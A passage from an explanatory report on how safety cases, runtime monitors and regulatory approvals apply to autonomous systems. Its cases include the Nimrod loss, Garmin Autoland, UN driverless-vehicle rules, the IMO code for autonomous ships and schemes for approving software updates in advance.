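A developer could combine the methods, using SACE for a delivery robot, AMLAS for its camera software and Assurance 2.0 to challenge both arguments. The last gap in the table is a practical problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. The argument included a claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Assurance 2.0 helped expose a doubt about that claim but gave no threshold for accepting the evidence, so the people deciding on deployment would have to set one.

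### Runtime monitors as evidence

Rushby writes the central claim of a safety case as

$$A_1, \dots, A_n, S \vdash R,$$

which means that the design $S$ provably meets the requirement $R$ as long as the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ are true. Assessors normally judge the assumptions before release. Rushby proposes that monitors check some of them during operation, so that part of the certification takes place while the system runs.

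Some assumptions cannot be checked directly. A monitor on the 777 could not simply have counted the faulty accelerometers, because a system that could always identify its faulty parts could tolerate them with little difficulty. Rushby also suggests comparing the software's behaviour in operation with its behaviour in tests. A difference may mean only that the testers missed a harmless situation, so logging it may be the right response.

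Monitors can check the requirement $R$ too, if engineers take it from the safety argument for the whole aircraft. Checking the detailed requirements of each program would add little, because certified aircraft software rarely violates them. On the A340, those requirements were wrong. Rushby gives the example of a monitor that checks whether the fuel pumps run at least once an hour, which is something the aircraft needs.

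A monitor is also built on assumptions. In 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 reset itself because it was designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as impossible. The aircraft was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover. The safety case therefore has to cover the monitor and how it responds to what it detects.

In later slides, Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives a statistical reason for using monitors with machine learning. Testing alone cannot show the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires, so assessors also need confidence that the software has no faults. They can hardly get this for a neural network, which has training data in place of explicit requirements, but they may get it for a simple monitor. If $p$ is the chance that the main system does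 something unsafe and $q$ is the assessors' confidence that the monitor is free of faults, the chance that the pair fails is at most

$$p\,(1-q).$$

If the main system acts unsafely in one run in 1,000 and the assessors are 99% confident that the monitor is fault-free, the estimated chance of an unsafe run is one in 100,000. This holds only if a fault-free monitor always detects the danger and the fallback always works. If a sensor misreads, the monitor can miss the danger even when its program is perfect. Rushby leaves open whether a monitor may share sensors with the main system if it interprets them independently, and describes the approach as plausible but in need of research.

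A monitor also needs a written rule to check against, and some decisions have none. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers: reactions, rules and principles. In a car, reactions keep the vehicle in its lane, rules cover speed limits and rights of way, and principles determine when the car may break a rule, for instance by crossing to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Engineers can test the reactions and check the rules formally. Somebody has to decide which considerations take priority before engineers can check the principles, and the developer may not be free to choose. For example, when Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow a driver to break the speed limit even to save a life.

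### Updating the argument from operating data

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the safety case after release with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to its claims. For the resin plant, one indicator could be the number of batches in which a laboratory sample contains 1% oxygen or more when loading begins. A single such batch disproves the claim about loading even without an explosion, so developers would find the mistake much sooner than they would from an accident rate.

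The indicators may not cover every claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) analyses this weakness and proposes a second set of indicators to measure how well the first set works. For example, a developer could count incidents that no indicator warned of.

Operating data can also extend a safety claim over a longer period. In Rushby's slides, assessors who are more than 90% confident that an aircraft's software has no faults can make a cautious prediction for up to about ten times the hours it has already flown without failure. Test flights could justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft, and those months could justify another six with more aircraft. The prediction assumes that later flights resemble earlier ones, so a software update or a new climate would interrupt the sequence.

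### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, completed 18 months earlier. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In a 2013 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said the work produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe, which "it manifestly was not".

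According to passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. It missed the fire risks from a duct and from the air-to-air refuelling modification. Thirty years of flying was evidence that such a fire was rare, but not that the hazard was absent.

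Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, argues that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. People who must write one already know the conclusion they are supposed to reach, so the bias can affect both what they look for and what they report. In a mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she contrasted this with a prescribed process, in which the developer does not choose what to show the regulator. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

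In the same thread, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it too. It's a fair question, because an engineer can also tick a box out of habit. Still, a fixed list of tests leaves the developer less room to omit an awkward result. The list can miss a hazard, though, and this is more likely with a new kind of system.

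The loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 is weaker evidence against safety cases than critics sometimes suggest. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the inquiry as finding that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. But the inquiry also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, according to an extract from Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, wanted safety cases to be shorter and renamed "risk cases", but did not recommend abolishing them.

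### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts on the development team assess the technical details. The Nimrod inquiry found that the safety case's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, had not properly checked the work. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers usually arrive late, when changes are expensive.

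Another approach is to start from work meant to find danger. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) builds the argument on hazard analyses for this reason. This helps if the analysts are really looking for hazards, but the belief that an aircraft is "safe anyway" can weaken a hazard analysis as easily as a safety case.

Assurance 2.0 makes searching for counter-evidence part of building the safety argument. Developers record each defeater, or objection to the argument, and can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. A countercase for the Nimrod would have had to describe how the aircraft could catch fire, which might have led its writers to the duct. Later assessors can also see which objections the team considered and how it answered them.

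There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for their value "poor". All three helped to write SACE, so their judgment carries some weight. The main study they found relied on published literature and practitioners' own accounts. They regard reports from successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They reject the criticism that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also note that researchers have not shown most other safety activities to be effective either.

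The newer remedies have no better record. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters, or doubts, about published safety cases but leaves tests with users to future work. Confidence scores are no substitute for such tests. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one score that compares the number of resolved defeaters with the total. By that measure, a careless team that finds three defeaters and resolves them all would seem to have a better case than a careful team that resolves 19 out of 20. NASA (2016) reviewed methods for calculating confidence in an argument and found little evidence that their results are trustworthy.

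Habli and colleagues explain that a full trial is unlikely because managers would have to pay for the same safety work twice, using different methods. A smaller experiment would be affordable. Researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, give it to several review teams, ask half of the teams to write a countercase, and compare how many faults each group finds.

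## Getting approval and keeping it valid

Someone with authority usually has to approve a system before it enters service, even if its safety argument is sound. The approving body and the evidence it examines differ between aircraft, road vehicles and ships.

| | Emergency landing system for aircraft | Driverless vehicle under the new UN Regulation | Autonomous cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gains approval | The system as installed in one aircraft model, with limits on its use | A type of vehicle with its automated driving system | The ship's autonomous and remote functions, and any control centre ashore |
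| Who judges | A national aviation authority | One country's approval authority, whose decision other countries recognise | The administration of the country whose flag the ship flies |
| Main evidence | Failure analysis, software reviews and flight tests | Audited safety management, a safety case and several kinds of test | A description of who or what does each task, and a risk assessment |
| What happens afterwards | The authority studies incidents and may change training or procedures | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authority | The ship keeps event records, and the administration carries out surveys |

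Each approval covers a particular system in a particular use. The use can change while the system stays the same, as happened in an emergency over Colorado in December 2025.

### How Autoland won approval

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed Emergency Autoland to land an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a 1999 accident inspired the system. A Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

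A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with one button. It can also start by itself, for instance after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, a separate Garmin function that takes the aircraft lower when cabin pressure is abnormally low. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The autopilot and automatic throttle keep the wings level and hold the speed, or climb if there is high ground nearby.
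2. The software chooses an airport, using fixed facts such as the size of the runway and changing ones such as wind and rain.
3. The aircraft flies there while a synthetic voice broadcasts its position and the words "pilot incapacitation".
4. It makes the approach, raises its nose just above the runway and touches down.
5. It stays on the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down its engines.

Autoland cannot perform a go-around, in which a pilot breaks off an approach and climbs away to try again. If a vehicle strays onto the runway at the last moment, its landing procedure has no step for avoiding the vehicle.

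Airliners have long been able to land automatically in very poor visibility. The standards for those systems require two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, as well as a suitably equipped airport. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that the full requirements would have put Autoland out of reach for many small aircraft. Garmin argued that Autoland should be allowed to meet a lower reliability standard because it takes over after a "post-catastrophic" event, when the flight would otherwise probably end in a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) generally agreed. Garmin still had to flight-test the system extensively and analyse how it could fail, and it won its first certification in 2020. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has specified which requirements the regulators relaxed.

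Some invented figures show why the argument is reasonable. Suppose that pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and that every such flight would otherwise crash. If Autoland lands 99 of every 100 of them safely, crashes from this cause fall to one in 100 million hours. A 1% failure rate would be intolerable in a system that landed every flight, but in this example Autoland lands only flights that would otherwise crash.

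The argument applies only when nobody else can land the aircraft. Reliable Robotics cannot assume this, because it is developing an autopilot for every phase of normal flight. It is designing its system to meet both the existing automatic-landing standards and the safety requirements for small aeroplanes.

### Two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there safely. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes Garmin as calling this the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in a real emergency.

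Autoland had announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave it engaged. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explained that the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also mentioned the "all-or-nothing" design of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored Autoland and were ready to take back control.

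Whether the pilots should have used Autoland is disputed. The FAA-approved supplement to the flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River Aviation relied on a different rule that lets the pilot in command depart from any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate Autoland and that nobody may use it outside an emergency. That answer does not settle whether two healthy pilots may use it in a real emergency.

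The pilots may well have had the legal authority to leave Autoland on, but that does not make the evidence behind its approval apply to their flight. Suppose alert crews land safely after 999 of every 1,000 pressure failures. If they all handed over to a system that succeeds 99 times in 100, crashes after pressure failures would become ten times as common. These pilots faced worse conditions than most and could still intervene, so leaving Autoland on may have been the safer choice, but one successful landing cannot show whether it was.

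Autoland also gave the King Air's crew little help in supervising it. Garmin had expected frightened passengers at the controls and designed the system to work if the crew could do nothing. A nearby pilot recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Somebody else on the radio said that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. The manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot go around, so a supervising pilot might wait for it to do so.

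The FAA said it was investigating and that its findings could lead to changes in training and procedures. It had announced no findings when The Air Current reported on the flight. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event. Pilots have come to use emergency equipment more widely before. When the aircraft maker Cirrus introduced a parachute for the whole aeroplane, other pilots criticised some of those who used it when they might have been able to land. Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and using it has become normal. If conscious pilots come to use Autoland in the same way, its approval will need evidence about how well they can supervise it.

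### Approving machine learning in aircraft

The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic, like the scripted automation in a burner controller. Regulators have less experience with machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with uses where mistakes matter less. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

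An applicant with a machine-learning component may still have to agree with the authority on the evidence case by case. Merlin, an American company, did this in New Zealand for an autonomous flight system meant to operate from take-off to touchdown. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, reports that the country's Civil Aviation Authority completed its third software review in August. The review covered the computer that directs the flight path and the component that interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control, replies to them and turns them into commands.

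The first review, in 2023, covered Merlin's plans for the software. The third examined whether Merlin had tested and verified the software against its requirements. Merlin also closed an issue paper on the machine learning in the speech component. When existing guidance does not fit, regulators use such papers to settle how an applicant will meet the rules. Merlin says that it and the authority have agreed on the evidence needed to evaluate the component.

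That evidence has to connect speech-recognition errors to what the aircraft does. If the component transcribes the controller's "one zero thousand" as "one one thousand", the flight computer could work correctly and still climb to 11,000 feet, into the path of another aircraft. An average word-recognition score would be a poor measure of that risk, because most words in a radio message matter less than the altitude.

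The August review was not a final certification. The FAA is taking part under an agreement between the United States and New Zealand, and could later validate New Zealand's approval for use in the United States.

### Two UN instruments for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two instruments under separate treaties, with different legal effects, although news reports often describe them as a single regulation.

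UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement based on type approval, in which an authority in one country examines a type of vehicle before sale and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the result. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the June vote.

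Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulation does not directly bind manufacturers. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each signatory is expected to begin a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that finds it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation.

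Support for the text therefore doesn't guarantee that it will become national law. The United States backed it, but the law firm Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write it into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July, NHTSA instead began consulting on an update to its voluntary guidance, with comments open for a year. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

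### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require an assessment of the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the set of responsibilities and processes it uses to find hazards, make safety decisions and control changes. Auditors check this system because the manufacturer will keep updating the vehicle's software long after an assessor has tested the vehicle.

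The manufacturer has to write a safety case showing that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk within its operating envelope. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Sidley notes that the draft emphasized the credibility of simulation tools, so that assessors can judge which results to rely on.

Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these may take place in simulation and may cover conditions inside, at the edge of or outside the operating envelope. For a shuttle limited to 2.5 mm of rain an hour, an assessor could check that it drives safely in 2.4 mm and stops safely when the rain reaches 3 mm. Another proposal for the guidance would require manufacturers to find the root cause of a collision during testing and, if the driving system contributed, to show before approval how they had corrected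 the problem.

The rules set few numerical limits to judge these results against. An automated vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". According to Sidley, the draft set no quantitative performance limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group confirmed that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

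The UN texts call the end state of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition", but some important details remain open. In a September paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom asked how to define this condition and what obligations apply once a vehicle has reached it, including after a collision. The Cruise accident shows why the answers matter, since the taxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach a safer place to stop.

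### Reporting problems in service

Even a large test programme misses some dangers, so the rules require monitoring after sale. The draft set up three levels of reporting, according to comments to NHTSA by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). Manufacturers must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant events, and report periodically on broader trends. Each vehicle must also store safety data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

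Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the distance driven. If one fleet has 12 crashes in 2 million miles and another has 20 in 10 million, the second fleet has more crashes but a third of the crash rate. Consumer Reports also wants to know whether the vehicle had left its operating envelope, started a fallback or received remote help. For a long procedure, the equivalent report would include the number of runs, the step where the trouble began and how the run ended.

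Regulators are also interested in safety performance indicators, such as how closely a vehicle follows the one ahead. European Commission research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. Following distance would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), compared with 50% by chance.

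Even with that good score, most warnings would come from harmless trips. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of trips that end in a crash and 10% of all others. If one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one in 12,500 flagged trips does. The indicator would be better for comparing two software versions across a fleet than for judging a single trip.

More reporting also creates more paperwork. The U.S. Department of Transportation is seeking to renew incident reporting with streamlined requirements that focus on safety-critical information. This would reduce the paperwork, but leaving out minor events could hide early signs of a serious fault.

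### Ships with a master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code took effect on 1 July. It is not mandatory, so its effect depends on how each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) uses it in approvals. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that the code can apply to a single autonomous function, such as navigation, even if a crew on board does everything else.

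Approval starts with a concept of operations, which identifies which functions are autonomous or remote, how people and software divide them, and who supervises. For example, software might steer in open water while a remote operator takes over near port and a small crew looks after the engines. The flag state also requires a risk assessment. The control centre needs its own certificate from each flag state whose ships it operates.

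A human master remains responsible for the ship throughout the voyage but may work from the control centre. The legal scholar da Luz sets out the conditions in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. The master should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each handover must give the new master time to understand the situation. The override should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls, because otherwise a frozen navigation computer could block the command to bypass it.

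Da Luz sees the main danger as a "capability gap", in which a master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time or means to act on it. For example, international law requires a master to help people in danger at sea, even when the master is ashore. A master who can see survivors on a camera but cannot get them out of the water has no practical way to carry out this duty, so the code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew.

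The ship must record enough for investigators to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, and keep those records for at least 30 days. On a 35-day voyage, a system that deleted records after 30 days would have lost the first five days by arrival. An operator would do better to keep records of the whole voyage, because an early mistake may cause trouble only near the end.

The code's non-mandatory period is meant to provide experience for a binding version. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable:

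| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Begin work on a framework for collecting experience |
| 2028 | Develop the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt it |
| 1 January 2032 | Bring it into force |

DNV says the last date is the earliest possible and that the IMO may revisit it. The IMO could also adopt the mandatory code before it has finished collecting experience, which makes the choice of what to collect more important. Da Luz thinks that near misses and failed attempts to intervene may be more informative than routine voyages, and that the trials should include poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure.

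### Changes that reopen an approval

A system usually changes after it is approved. Whether a change needs a new assessment should depend on which claims in the safety case relied on the part that changed.

| Change | Example | Evidence that may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A vehicle receives a retrained network for detecting pedestrians | Tests of the old network, and complete runs that used it |
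| New procedure | Autoland gains a go-around | Analysis of the approach, the terrain and the fuel needed |
| New sensor | A ship's new radar has a different range | Monitor thresholds and the time available to respond |
| Wider operating envelope | A shuttle begins to run in snow | Hazard analysis, training data and checks on the simulator |
| New kind of user | Conscious pilots supervise Autoland | The assumption that nobody could otherwise land the aircraft |

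The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Replacing the colours on a display may alter thousands of lines of code without affecting safety, whereas changing one number could raise the temperature at which a monitor injects the reaction inhibitor. A new model is particularly hard to assess because retraining can alter its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the intended improvement.

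Aviation authorities distinguish minor changes to an approved design from major ones, which need closer examination. UN vehicle regulations generally require manufacturers to report changes to an approved type, and the authority decides whether the existing approval can cover them. The new driving rules still need more detail for software that changes often, and the drafting group's list of future work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes system updates and the thresholds that would apply to them.

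In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal aims to avoid reapproval of model updates. This would let manufacturers correct faults faster, but a company can follow a sound process and still produce a worse model. The updated vehicle would therefore need testing as well.

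If a driving system were approved as a separate unit, several manufacturers could install it without repeating the same audits. British officials have said this could leave it unclear who is legally responsible. A system tested in a small car might also brake too late in a heavy van, so each vehicle would need its own validation.

### Approving changes in advance

A medical-device manufacturer can avoid a new application for every update by asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled software, the manufacturer lists the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.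 Other changes go through the normal process.

A plan for software that detects tumours in scans might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test set. The plan would not allow the company to use the software for a different disease.

Each update should be compared with the approved version as well as the previous one. Suppose a plan lets each update lower the tumour detection rate by up to half a percentage point from the version before it. Ten permitted updates could reduce the rate from 99% to 94%. A fixed minimum of 95% would prevent this.

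Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a technical process for updating robots. They treat each new version of a skill as a candidate and check four things:

- whether the rest of the robot can still call the skill correctly
- whether the existing safety rules still constrain it
- whether its behaviour has changed in undesirable ways
- whether the robot can still stop, recover and return to the old version

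A candidate software version first runs in a sandbox, then in shadow mode, where it receives the robot's inputs while the old version stays in control. If it passes, the robot activates it, monitors it and can roll back to the old version.

Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated robot arm through six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random starting points. When the robot installed every upgrade directly, it completed 72.9% of tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, it completed 67.4% of tasks and had no unsafe activations. Forty percent of the faults introduced by upgrades showed up in shadow mode but not in the sandbox. Rollback worked in 79.8% of cases where behaviour drifted after activation.

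The benefit is clear in this test, but if each of the 15 repeats counts as one independent trial, seeing no unsafe upgrades is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%. About one rollback in five also failed, so the robot needs another safe response when it cannot return to the old version. Shadow mode has the same limitation as tests on recorded data, because the candidate's commands never affect what the robot senses next.

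| | FDA change plan | Robot upgrade process |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA authorises the plan, and the manufacturer applies it | The robot's software decides on each version |
| Which changes qualify | Those that the manufacturer described in advance | Any new version of a skill that passes the checks |
| Main protection | Agreed limits and test methods | Compatibility checks, trial stages, monitoring and rollback |
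| Main weakness | Unexpected changes need a new application | No outside authority decides whether the checks are adequate |

The two approaches could work together, with a regulator authorising a limited set of changes and the robot's software running the agreed checks before each one. Long procedures would also need a rule that the robot should switch software versions only between runs or at a safe stopping point, because a new version installed partway through an operation might misread the old one's record of completed steps. An emergency rollback should include a fresh check of the robot's surroundings.

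### How much to leave to the assessor

The UN driving rules and the MASS Code are goal-based, meaning they set the result a developer must achieve and leave much of the method open. Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a "competent and careful" human driver means little unless the regulator says how to measure it. It also warns that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become self-approval without independent review.

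Type approval requires review by an outside authority, but two authorities may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One might accept 10 million simulated miles as proof that a vehicle handles pedestrians safely, while another asks for more track tests. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer would have reason to apply to the less demanding authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also covered those that receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom replied that they covered only the authority granting it. The receiving country therefore depends on the expertise of the country that did the assessment.

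In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for guidance meant to make assessments more consistent. That is about two months after the regulation could take effect, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

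The case for goal-based rules is that detailed ones can become obsolete before they take effect. The UN rules took about ten years to complete, and during that time some developers moved towards end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. Such a system may have no separate object detector, so a rule that required testing one could not be applied, but a goal such as avoiding collisions still would be. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to explain and to reproduce after an accident.

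Developers can also tune a system to pass fixed tests. A vehicle that stops for a standard dummy on a test track may fail to stop for a person pushing a bicycle. An assessor who can choose new scenarios is more likely to find such failures, but must know enough to choose well and have the authority to refuse approval.

Regulators can combine the two approaches by requiring every vehicle to pass a few measurable tests, such as detecting a pedestrian at a stated distance in the dark, and using the safety case for everything the tests leave out. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" of this kind. The UN guidance document may not create new obligations, so binding tests would have to come from amendments to the regulation or from national law. China's delegate said in January that the country's rules would build on the UN draft and add more detailed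 provisions.
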